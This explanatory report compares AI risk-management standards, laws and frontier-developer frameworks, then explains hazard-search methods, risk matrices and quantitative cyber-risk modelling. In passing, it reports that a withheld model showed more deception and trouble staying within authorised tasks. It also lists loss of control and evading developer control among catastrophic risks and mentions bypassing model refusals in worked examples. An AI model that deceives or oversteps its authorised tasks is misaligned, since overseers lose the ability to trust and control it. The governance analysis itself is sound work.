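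A companion document from July 2024 lists twelve risks of generative AI, from help with biological weapons to confident falsehoods, but leaves organisations to estimate how likely each one is. It had reason to do so, since *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) judged the methods for assessing general-purpose AI "too nascent" for good quantitative analysis. The report also counted NIST's framework among the few prominent ones made for AI.

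The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have published three relevant standards, including two guidance documents. ISO/IEC 23894, from February 2023, takes the steps of ISO's general risk standard (identify, analyse, evaluate and treat) and adds sources of risk typical of AI. ISO/IEC 42005, from May 2025, covers assessing how a system affects individuals, groups and society, and mostly concerns when to do the assessment and what to write down.

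Companies have been able to obtain a certificate for the third, ISO/IEC 42001, since December 2023. It requires a risk assessment process designed so that repeated assessments can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results". This wording is close to two of the requirements for a scientific assessment, reproducibility and validity. But each company designs its own process, and an auditor mainly checks that the process exists, that staff follow it and that the records are in order. To find out whether the results are consistent, different people would have to repeat the assessment.

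### Article 9 and the standard being written for it

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as "high-risk", such as screening job applicants or controlling a safety component in a machine. Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must then estimate and evaluate the risks in both normal use and foreseeable misuse, evaluate any further risks found by monitoring after the sale, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance. Setting thresholds in advance is good scientific practice because the provider cannot adjust them to fit the result, but the provider still chooses what they are.

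The EU postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards behind them were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published one standard, on quality management. If a provider follows such a "harmonised" standard, the authorities assume that it complies with the law (a "presumption of conformity").

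The standard on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) (prEN 18228), is still a draft. It went out for comment in May, and the German consultation ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The draft sets out a process from finding hazards to monitoring the system after sale, and an annex gives examples of hazards and the scenarios they could lead to. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It follows the product-safety tradition and borrows definitions from the medical-device standard ISO 14971, which also leaves the acceptable level to the manufacturer. Other standards may require specific methods for particular systems. A later standard for prescription software, for example, could specify the scale and the calculation.

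### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

A separate chapter of the AI Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turned this duty into ten commitments. The drafters expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under these commitments, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

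The Code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. Signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity (*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). According to the European Parliament timeline, the Commission has not yet asked for a harmonised standard on general-purpose models, so for now the Code is the most detailed text available. The Commission could enforce the underlying duties from 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

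A signatory begins by identifying risks. It has to consider a broad list of possibilities, and four risks are compulsory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers

For each risk, the signatory develops "appropriate" scenarios and decides how many to include and how detailed to make them. It then collects evidence from tests of the model, past incidents, expert interviews and monitoring after release. Measure 3.3 requires it to model how the harm could happen, and Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the harm's probability and severity.

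The Code's rules for testing models are fairly strict. Tests must be valid both inside and outside the test environment, and reproducible, which the Code defines as giving consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. Testers should have a relevant doctorate, three years of relevant work or something equivalent, and the Code describes at least 20 working days as an appropriate amount of time for most risks. It is less strict about how the company turns test results into a risk estimate. Measure 3.4 allows a single word such as "moderate", a grid of likelihood and impact, or a probability distribution. One company could therefore call the risk of a major cyberattack "moderate" while another put it at 2–5% a year with damage of €1–5 billion, and nobody could tell which had estimated the higher risk.

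The Code precisely defines the outside attacker that companies should protect a model from in its section on theft. The standard attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals, with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. This gives companies a common threat to test their defences against. The Code has no comparable definition for a bioweapon or a cyberattack on a power grid.

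Two less prominent provisions do require companies to make claims that could turn out wrong. A signatory must estimate when its models will reach the next level of risk it has defined, as a range of dates or a probability distribution. This estimate covers what models will be able to do, but not how much harm will follow. When a signatory reports on a model, it must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for the model's safety would no longer hold. For example, if a company wrote that its case depended on no one bypassing the model's refusals, and someone later bypassed them, the case would have failed.

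### What counts as the "state of the art"?

Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling that is "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that "goes beyond best practice", and best practice as whatever providers accept as best. Simply copying competitors is therefore not enough, but the measure does not name a method to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on what the state of the art is.

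The Commission has also used "state of the art" in nearly the opposite sense. Its request for standards on high-risk systems, quoted in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), describes the state of the art as accepted good practice, which need not include research still at an experimental stage. The CEN-CENELEC draft adopts that meaning. Most methods for calculating AI risk are experimental. The Code might therefore require a company to use a new probability model of cyberattacks for its chatbot model, while the draft standard would let the same company ignore it when assessing its recruitment software.

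*Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (Eder, Oueslati and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and its partners, argues that company practice alone cannot determine the state of the art, which has to emerge from scientific debate among scholars, civil society and independent experts. This follows from the glossary, because if best practice is what companies accept, a state of the art that goes beyond it needs another source of approval.

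Under their proposal, a method must be available, meaning that a company could technically adopt it now; proportionate, meaning that its effectiveness justifies its burden; and verifiable by independent experts. *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), by The Future Society, which co-authored the proposal, explains that verifiability requires transparent documentation and, for empirical tests, reproducible results.

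Under the proposed procedure, the AI Office (the Commission's enforcement body for these rules) and others would look for gaps in current practice. Anyone could then submit a method that fills a gap, with supporting evidence. The AI Office would decide whether the method qualifies, with help from a panel of independent scientists if necessary, and announce the result. The Future Society also wants the office to keep a register of state-of-the-art measures, with restricted access to sensitive details. For example, a university group that found a better way to estimate damage from cyberattacks could submit its method. Once the register listed it, signatories would have to use that method or something at least as good.

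This would be an improvement, because a company could no longer decide in private that its own method was at the forefront. It works best for things people can test. If two filters for dangerous requests compete, experts can attack both and count what gets through. A risk model, however, is effective if its estimates are accurate, and nobody has an independent measure of that accuracy for rare catastrophes. The Future Society lists peer review, independent reproduction and expert elicitation as ways to validate a claim, so a risk model whose inputs came from experts could pass because other experts found it reasonable. Independent reproduction is a much tougher test, and the AI Office could require it for any method that produces a number.

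Until there is such a procedure, the company makes the initial choice. The Code requires it to keep a justification of that choice, which the AI Office may ask to see. The Commission has given more guidance on who should be responsible for the work. Its October report, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), includes a detailed checklist for assigning risk oversight, ownership, support and assurance within a company.

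### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to summarise their assessments when they release a model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must arise in one of the ways the law lists, which include the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

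SB 53 specifies the kind of harm and its minimum size, but it sets no probability above which a risk becomes "material" and leaves the method of assessment to the developer. The law holds developers to what they publish, with fines of up to $1 million for breaking their own framework or making false statements about catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that because companies have most of the expertise, the state lets them design the practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it.

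New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court applying that rule would have needed some estimate of the risk. The version agreed with the governor instead follows SB 53 closely and relies on published frameworks and incident reports.

The table shows what each instrument fixes and what it leaves to the organisation doing the assessment.

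| Instrument | Status, December 2026 | Scenarios | Scale | Evidence | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Voluntary, since 2023 | Open | Open | Organisation picks the metrics | Open |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance, since 2023 | Typical sources of AI risk | Open | Open | Open |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certifiable, since 2023 | Open | Open | Records of the process | Open, but repeat results should be consistent |
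| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance, since 2025 | Effects on people and society | Open | Topics to document | Open |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Law, applies from December 2027 | Intended use and foreseeable misuse | Open | Tests with pass marks set in advance, monitoring | Open |
| prEN 18228 | Draft | Examples in an annex | Provider sets criteria for acceptable risk | Testing and monitoring | Other standards may require specific methods |
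| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, since 2025 | Four compulsory risks, scenarios open | Words or numbers | Detailed rules for model tests | "State of the art" |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | Listed routes to catastrophe | Minimum harm only | Developer chooses and discloses | Open |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in force from January 2027 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Open |

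### Capability thresholds in place of risk estimates

Most of the leading developers had their own frameworks before these laws applied. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the Code. Most of these frameworks rely on capability thresholds, levels of model ability that trigger safeguards. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in making a known threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The procedure never requires an estimate of how likely that harm is.

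The Code follows the same approach. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers "in terms of model capabilities", and they may also include risk estimates in the definition. Signatories must consider their estimate of probability and severity when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but the estimate need not determine the model's tier.

A good reason for this choice is that people can test capabilities now. A company can give a model several hundred questions about laboratory problems, or compare novices who have the model with novices who do not, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Neither has to guess how many people want to build a weapon. The company can also commit to a response before it sees the results. It can act when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, whereas a rule based on probability would require it to agree on a number first.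 In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons.

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024) that limits on risk itself are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore advised companies to decide how much risk is too much, use that to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds for day-to-day decisions. A company that skips the first step cannot explain why its threshold is at one level rather than another.

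The drawback is that a capability test does not estimate the harm itself. Suppose a model raises the success rate of attempts to break into hospital networks from 1% to 2%. If criminals make 50 attempts a year, the model adds one break-in every two years. If they make 5,000, it adds 50 a year. The test gives the same result in both cases. It would also give the same result for a model that 100 vetted laboratories can use and for one that anyone can download, even though the risks are very different.

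Thresholds become less informative once models have passed them. After OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology in July 2025, the important question was whether the safeguards were good enough. Answering it requires judging how often the safeguards will fail, who will get past them and what those people will do, which are the uncertainties the threshold was meant to avoid.

Some thresholds are easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. In its August 2025 framework, xAI set itself a limit of a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a public honesty test. Anyone with access to the model can check this, so it is falsifiable, but a model that lies 49% of the time under pressure would pass. Companies also define their risk levels differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Risk Tiers* acknowledges that this variety has encouraged experimentation, but finds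 that it makes developers hard to compare and obscures the overall risk. It calls for a more standardised approach.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026, but on 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The *Journal* reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

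From this, outsiders learned that OpenAI's internal tests against its own rules can stop a planned release. They also learned what sort of behaviour was at fault. But "below our standards" doesn't estimate the risk. To judge the decision, an outsider would need to know the tests, the pass mark, the model's score and how closely behaviour in the tests matches behaviour in use. Even that information would not show whether releasing the model would have led to one serious incident a year or a thousand, and OpenAI may not know either.

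Later events also cannot show whether the decision to withhold the model was right, because nobody will see what it would have done in public use. The disclosure rules are also weakest in this situation. The Code's model report and SB 53's summary are both due when a company releases a model, so the company may never produce either for a model it withholds. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195* (2026). An outsider would need both models' scores on the same tests, with the same pass mark, to tell whether the company had improved the model or relaxed its standard.

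### The case for regulating the process

These documents don't prescribe a risk calculation, and it would be unfair to blame their drafters, because no such calculation exists. If a law required every company to report its expected deaths per year, most of the numbers reported in 2026 would be guesses, and the law would make them seem more reliable than they are. *Trust but Verify* calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which regulators may entrench ineffective policies if they act early and may leave society exposed if they wait. Process rules can help because they can produce the evidence needed to write better rules. After a few years of SB 53, California should have frameworks, assessments and incident reports to compare.

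Process rules also suit many different systems. Prescription software, a credit-scoring model and a coding agent need different lists of scenarios, but a rule can require all their makers to write one. Auditors can start work immediately, because they don't need a validated risk model to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, recorded its assumptions and gave somebody the authority to stop a release. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) expects the Code to make companies' practices safer on these grounds, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

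*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) objects that rules of this kind cover both too much and too little. A requirement that makes sense for credit scoring in a bank may be wrong for moderating posts on a social network, and the rules may miss harms that come from the design of a whole platform. This is a fair criticism of detailed process rules. Vaguer rules avoid it but leave more for the company to decide.

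The standards are sometimes vague for reasons other than immature science. In a doctoral thesis on AI regulation, Gornet found that standards bodies keep their texts general to avoid hard choices about values, so the standards repeat the ethics charters they were supposed to make concrete. When standards do contain such choices, outsiders may struggle to see who made them. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how standards bodies develop the AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

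An audit of the process can also miss the most important fault. Most or all of the ASSURANCE teams would probably have passed the kind of audit these standards describe, even though they disagreed widely about the truck unloading arm. An auditor who saw only one team's file would have had no reason to suspect the disagreement.

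## How can AI hazards be searched for systematically and graded in bands?

The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to assess four named risks but leaves each company to find the scenarios that could lead to them. Engineers usually find such scenarios by starting from a list of parts. A pump, for example, can fail to start, stop early or leak, and an engineer can list these failures for every pump in a plant and look up how often each happens. A general-purpose AI model has no such parts list because nobody can take it apart into components with known functions. The same model may be used for tasks as different as drafting a contract and operating a web browser, and its developer may retrain it or connect it to new tools after the assessment. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, compare the task to modelling a control system "whose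 logic could spontaneously rewrite itself during operation".

Wisakanto's team at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, adapted probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the method of the American reactor studies. A classical PRA often assumes an initiating event, such as the failure of one piece of equipment, according to *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* on the project's website, PRA for AI. In the team's version, the assessor instead begins by searching for hazards, then grades each scenario on fixed scales, with a spreadsheet as a guide to both stages.

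### Searching aspect by aspect

The assessor goes through the characteristics of the system, which the framework calls aspects, in four groups:

- capabilities, such as planning or reasoning
- domain knowledge, such as cybersecurity or psychology
- affordances, meaning the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, such as internet access
- impact domains, where the harm ends up: individuals, society or the biosphere

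Each group divides into narrower levels, down to single hazards. The upper levels are meant to cover everything, but the lowest levels list only examples. Assessors add their own hazards from incident databases, expert interviews or catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of hacking techniques.

Suppose the system is an office assistant that reads a small firm's email and drafts its letters. One aspect the assessor considers under capabilities is the ability to imitate another writer's style. She holds everything else fixed and supposes that this ability reaches the highest level plausible for the system. The assistant could then write fake invoices that look as if they came from a firm's regular supplier. This is a hazard of competence, because the system does a harmful task well. She also looks for hazards of incompetence, such as misreading a genuine invoice and paying it twice.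 In deeper versions of the procedure, she also considers pairs of aspects. For example, an assistant that can both imitate suppliers and send email could send thousands of fake invoices automatically.

She then traces the pathway from the hazard to the harm. Working forwards, she lists the events in order: a fraudster gets past the model's refusals, thousands of firms receive an invoice, some pay, and the money disappears. Working backwards, she starts from the lost money and lists what must have happened first. Somebody paid without checking, a bank account received the payment, and the invoice matched a real supplier. She realises from the last condition that the assistant could reveal who a firm's suppliers are, because it can read mailboxes. She had missed this when working forwards.

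Wisakanto and colleagues set no fixed end to the search. They write that how much searching is enough depends on the aspect, the context and the information available, and they ask assessors to record why they stopped. The procedure also has eleven versions of different depth. Two teams could therefore follow the instructions faithfully and produce different lists of hazards.

### Failure modes and control loops

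Two older methods search for hazards differently. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a process one step at a time. For each way a step could fail, the analyst scores the severity, the likelihood and the difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, and multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number". Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) treats a system as a set of controllers, which may be people, organisations or software, that give instructions to whatever they control and receive feedback from it. The analyst looks for instructions that would be unsafe if wrong, missing, badly timed or applied for the wrong length of time. STPA does not rate likelihood, as *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) notes.

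Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator for professional artists. They interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. They then analysed how the training data is prepared, how the model is combined with its filters, and how an artist uses the result. Across these three stages, they found 47 failure modes with FMEA and 47 unsafe control actions with STPA.

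STPA and FMEA produced many of the same findings. Both showed that a filter for removing non-English text might also remove new English words, including those that start in marginalised groups. Only STPA showed that the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to use. An FMEA table with one row for each filter has no place to record a delay between two teams. FMEA was more thorough within each step, because it made the analysts consider whether a filter might fail completely, fail partly or remove too much. Its scores also rank the failures by priority, which STPA cannot do.

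That order is fragile, however. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) warns that the scores are often subjective, which can make the priority number vary widely. An analyst who scores a failure 5 on all three scales gets 125, while one who scores it 4 on each gets 64 and one who scores it 6 on each gets 216.

Both methods have needed additions for AI. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to cover failures of tools, planning and communication between AI agents. The changes to STPA go further. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied a Dutch model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies. The doctor is formally in control, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on every alarm, the model in effect controls the doctor. The revised method therefore lets the two swap places in the diagram.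 It also adds a class of scenario in which a model is retrained or updated and its existing safeguards are no longer adequate.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) turns a hazard into the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed the real capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. This gives the developer a clear goal, but checking whether it has been met requires measuring those capabilities. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but a model that fails the test may still have the ability if the testers did not draw it out.

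### How complete is the list?

Each of these searches depends on how the analyst maps the system. For the image generator, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found "use of the platform" too vague to analyse, so they limited that part of the study to making and publishing one specific output, such as a storyboard for a video. This made the search possible but excluded every other use. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares standard STPA with a version that also models the development process and the finer functions of the learned components. The standard version found only some of the hazards that the detailed one found. The detailed version took longer, and an even finer map might have revealed more hazards.

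Nobody can prove that a list of AI hazards is complete, but observations can reveal hazards it has missed. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* (2026) describes a public tool that shows catalogued risks alongside recorded incidents. An assessor could freeze a list today and count, a year later, how many new incidents involved hazards that were not on it.

A second check can be done without waiting. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two teams search separately and find 40 hazards each, with 20 in common, the best simple estimate is a total of 40 × 40 / 20 = 80 hazards. The teams have found 60 between them, so about 20 are missing. The estimate assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find. In practice both teams will find the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap, so the true number missing is probably higher. Even so, a regulator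 would learn more from this estimate than from the assessor's own note that the search had gone on long enough.

### From a pathway to a grade

The assessor then gives each scenario a severity and a likelihood. The framework has six severity levels, starting at one death or $10 million of damage. Most likelihood levels cover a factor of ten, over a period the assessor chooses, such as a year. The spreadsheet then looks up the pair in a matrix to find a risk level from 0 to 9. The table leaves out the lowest likelihood level, which is for events that are practically impossible.

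| Probability over the period | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
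| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

To find the likelihood, the assessor splits the scenario into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified formula for misuse:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misused} \mid \text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misused})$$

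For the fake invoices, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the assistant can write convincing ones. If it can, she thinks there is a 20% chance that organised fraudsters will use it on a large scale this year. If they do, she gives them a 25% chance of taking between $10 million and $200 million. The probability of a loss that size is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 4.5%. The severity is at the lowest level and the probability is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, so the risk level is 4. She puts the chance of a loss above $200 million, given large-scale misuse, at 1%. That outcome has a probability of 0.18% and is one severity level higher, so its risk level is also 4.

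Each factor needs its own kind of evidence. For the first factor, the company could ask bookkeepers to tell the assistant's invoices from real ones. The second depends on how many fraudsters have access, what they would gain over their current methods, and how often they get past the safeguards. A test by hired attackers covers only how often the safeguards fail. In the framework's example, a 30% success rate in bypassing a safety filter counts as partial evidence, which the assessor must adjust for the conditions of the test.

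The third factor is the easiest to estimate here, because people faked invoices long before AI and banks have records of the losses. But the formula does not subtract the baseline, the money that fraudsters would have taken without the assistant, so it does not give the uplift. It also doesn't fit the invoice paid twice, which involves no misuse.

If several people assess the system, they make their estimates separately, discuss any large differences and then adopt the highest estimate that remains. A report card then shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. The card can also sort the risks into six kinds of damage to society, such as the failure of critical infrastructure.

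Using the highest level stops a grave risk from disappearing into an average, but it also hides how risks add up. Suppose an assessor finds ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance of killing 1,000 people. Each is at level 6, so the report card shows a 6, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is 40%, which would be a 7. Splitting a scenario can also lower its level. If she had divided one of the 5% scenarios into ten variants with a 0.5% chance each, every variant would get a 5. A companion sheet counts the scenarios in each cell, so a careful reader could notice that there are many, but the method doesn't combine their probabilities.

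PRA for AI describes the spreadsheet as an alpha version and lists a detailed case study of a general-purpose foundation model among its upcoming updates. Assessors are supposed to calibrate their judgement against familiar events, but some of these reference points are wrong. One example for "1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100" is rolling a double six three times in a row, which has odds of 1 in 46,656, two bands lower. The spreadsheet also has no band for probabilities between 1 in a trillion and 1 in 100 million. These errors are easy to correct, but an assessor who relied on the dice example would be wrong by a factor of at least 20.

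### Two risks in one cell

Even with correct reference points, the bands would put very different risks in the same cell. For example, level 4 is assigned to the cell for at least 700 deaths and a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. That cell includes both a risk of 800 deaths with a probability of 1 in 8,000 and a risk of 36,000 deaths with a probability of 1 in 1,200. The first has an expected toll of 0.1 deaths and the second has an expected toll of 30, which is 300 times as high. The problem gets worse toward the right of the table because the severity bands widen. The lowest band runs from 1 death to 20, while the fifth runs from 3.5 million to 500 million. In the fifth band's column, the expected tolls of two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

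The matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. It assigns level 5 to a 2% chance of 25 deaths, which is half an expected death, but only level 4 to a 1 in 20,000 chance of two million deaths, which is 100 expected deaths. People who reject expected deaths as the way to compare risks usually want to give *more* weight to the catastrophe.

The risk analyst Tony Cox studied such errors mathematically and found, according to the blog Eight to Late (2009), that a matrix can rank risks worse than a random choice would when likelihood falls as severity rises. AI risks often follow this pattern, with many small frauds and very few conceivable catastrophes. The PRA for AI matrix probably does better than the simple grids Cox had in mind, because its bands go up by multiples and its diagonals roughly follow expected harm. It can still produce serious errors, as the two million deaths show.

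A tiny change that crosses the edge of a band can affect the level more than a large change within the band. A scenario with a probability of 11% and an estimated 690 deaths is at level 5. If the estimate rises to 710 deaths, the level jumps to 7. Similarly, if the maker of the office assistant adds a safeguard that cuts the chance of misuse from 20% to 5%, the risk falls by three-quarters but the level stays at 4. If the chance falls to 4% instead, the level drops to 3. A company that needed a 3 to release its product would have a strong reason to argue that the chance is 4% rather than 5%.

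Assessors tend to avoid the ends of a scale, which distorts the grades further. A review of risk matrices in petroleum engineering, which JPT summarised, lists this "centering bias" among the matrices' known faults.

### The case for wide bands

Wisakanto and colleagues reply that nobody can defend a figure such as 3.7% for an event that has never happened, and that asking for one produces false precision. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. The invoice example partly supports their argument. If the chance of misuse and the chance of harm could each be three times higher or lower, the probability of the smaller loss could range from 0.5% to 40%, but its risk level would still be either 3 or 4.

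They also require assessors to record the scenario, the evidence and the reasoning alongside the grade. This largely follows Cox's own advice, which was to use matrices "with caution, and only with careful explanations of embedded judgments". As the consultant Talbot points out, Cox did not want to abolish them.

The reply justifies giving a range instead of a single figure, but not fixing the edges of the range in advance. Suppose an assessor thinks a probability is somewhere between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200. Her range crosses the band edge at 1 in 1,000, so she has to pick a band, and a reader of the grade can't tell whether she was sure of it. She could instead report her own range, which implies no more precision than a band and changes only slightly when her estimate does. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) goes further and argues for full probability distributions,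 from which a computer can simulate the possible losses.

Numerical estimates need more evidence than bands and can also mislead. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, favour putting numbers on AI risks but warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially when they look precise. The same objection applies to a grade of 4, which looks like a measurement but covers a range of several hundredfold.

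Bands make most sense as a first sort. A team with 300 scenarios and time to analyse 20 properly can use the matrix to choose, provided it also takes a few from just below the cut. If a scenario is graded one level too high or too low, the team then wastes some work or examines the scenario late. If a regulator used the same grade to decide whether a company may release a model, the decision could depend on the difference between 690 and 710 estimated deaths.

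## How is an AI risk calculated as a distribution of possible harm?

To report a range of possible losses rather than pick a band, an assessor has to put a number on every factor in a scenario and then combine the numbers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the French nonprofit SaferAI, describes six steps for doing this: choose scenarios, split each one into factors, estimate the risk without AI, choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, estimate how much AI changes each factor, and combine the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues counts it among the few publications that are the foundation of AI risk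 modelling.

### Four factors and their product

For each kind of cyberattack, the calculation multiplies four factors:

$$\text{expected damage per year} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ is the number of attempts each one makes in a year, $P$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attempt. The table shows an example with invented figures.

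| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.20 | 20% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 12 | 15 | 1.25 | 25% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 7.5% | 1.50 | 45% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.10 | 11% |
| Expected damage per year | $12 million | $29.7 million | 2.475 | 100% (rounded) |

No factor rises by more than half, yet the expected damage rises about two and a half times.

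The last column needs some explanation, because there is no single way to divide the extra $17.7 million among the factors in dollars. If the number of attackers rises from 100 to 120 before anything else changes, it adds $2.4 million. If it rises after everything else has changed, it adds $4.95 million. Logarithms solve this problem by turning multiplication into addition:

$$\ln 1.20 + \ln 1.25 + \ln 1.50 + \ln 1.10 = 0.1823 + 0.2231 + 0.4055 + 0.0953 = 0.9062 = \ln 2.475$$

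Each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the total of the logarithms, so the chance of success accounts for 0.4055 / 0.9062, or 45%. A factor that falls gets a negative share. Murray and colleagues derive these shares from the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages a factor's contribution over every possible order of changing the factors. On a logarithmic scale, the contribution is the same in every order.

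These are shares of the proportional rise in expected damage, not of the dollar increase. If defenders brought the chance of success back to 5% and nothing else changed, the expected damage would fall from $29.7 million to $19.8 million. That would remove 56% of the extra damage, even though the chance of success has a 45% share of the proportional rise.

### Scenarios, factors and a baseline

SaferAI's team chose scenarios by combining lists of attackers, targets and attack types, which gave 560 candidates. It kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to change with AI. Murray and colleagues admit that this favours familiar attacks, but think the bias may be justified because they look only a year ahead.

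The team then splits the attack's chance of success into a chance for each step. A step belongs in the model only if failing at it would stop the attack. When a step has several parts, its chance of success depends on how they combine. Suppose two independent parts succeed 30% and 40% of the time. If the attacker needs both, the step's chance of success is 12%. If either is enough and the attacker can try both, it is 58%. If the attacker has to commit to one, it is between 30% and 40%, depending on how often attackers choose each.

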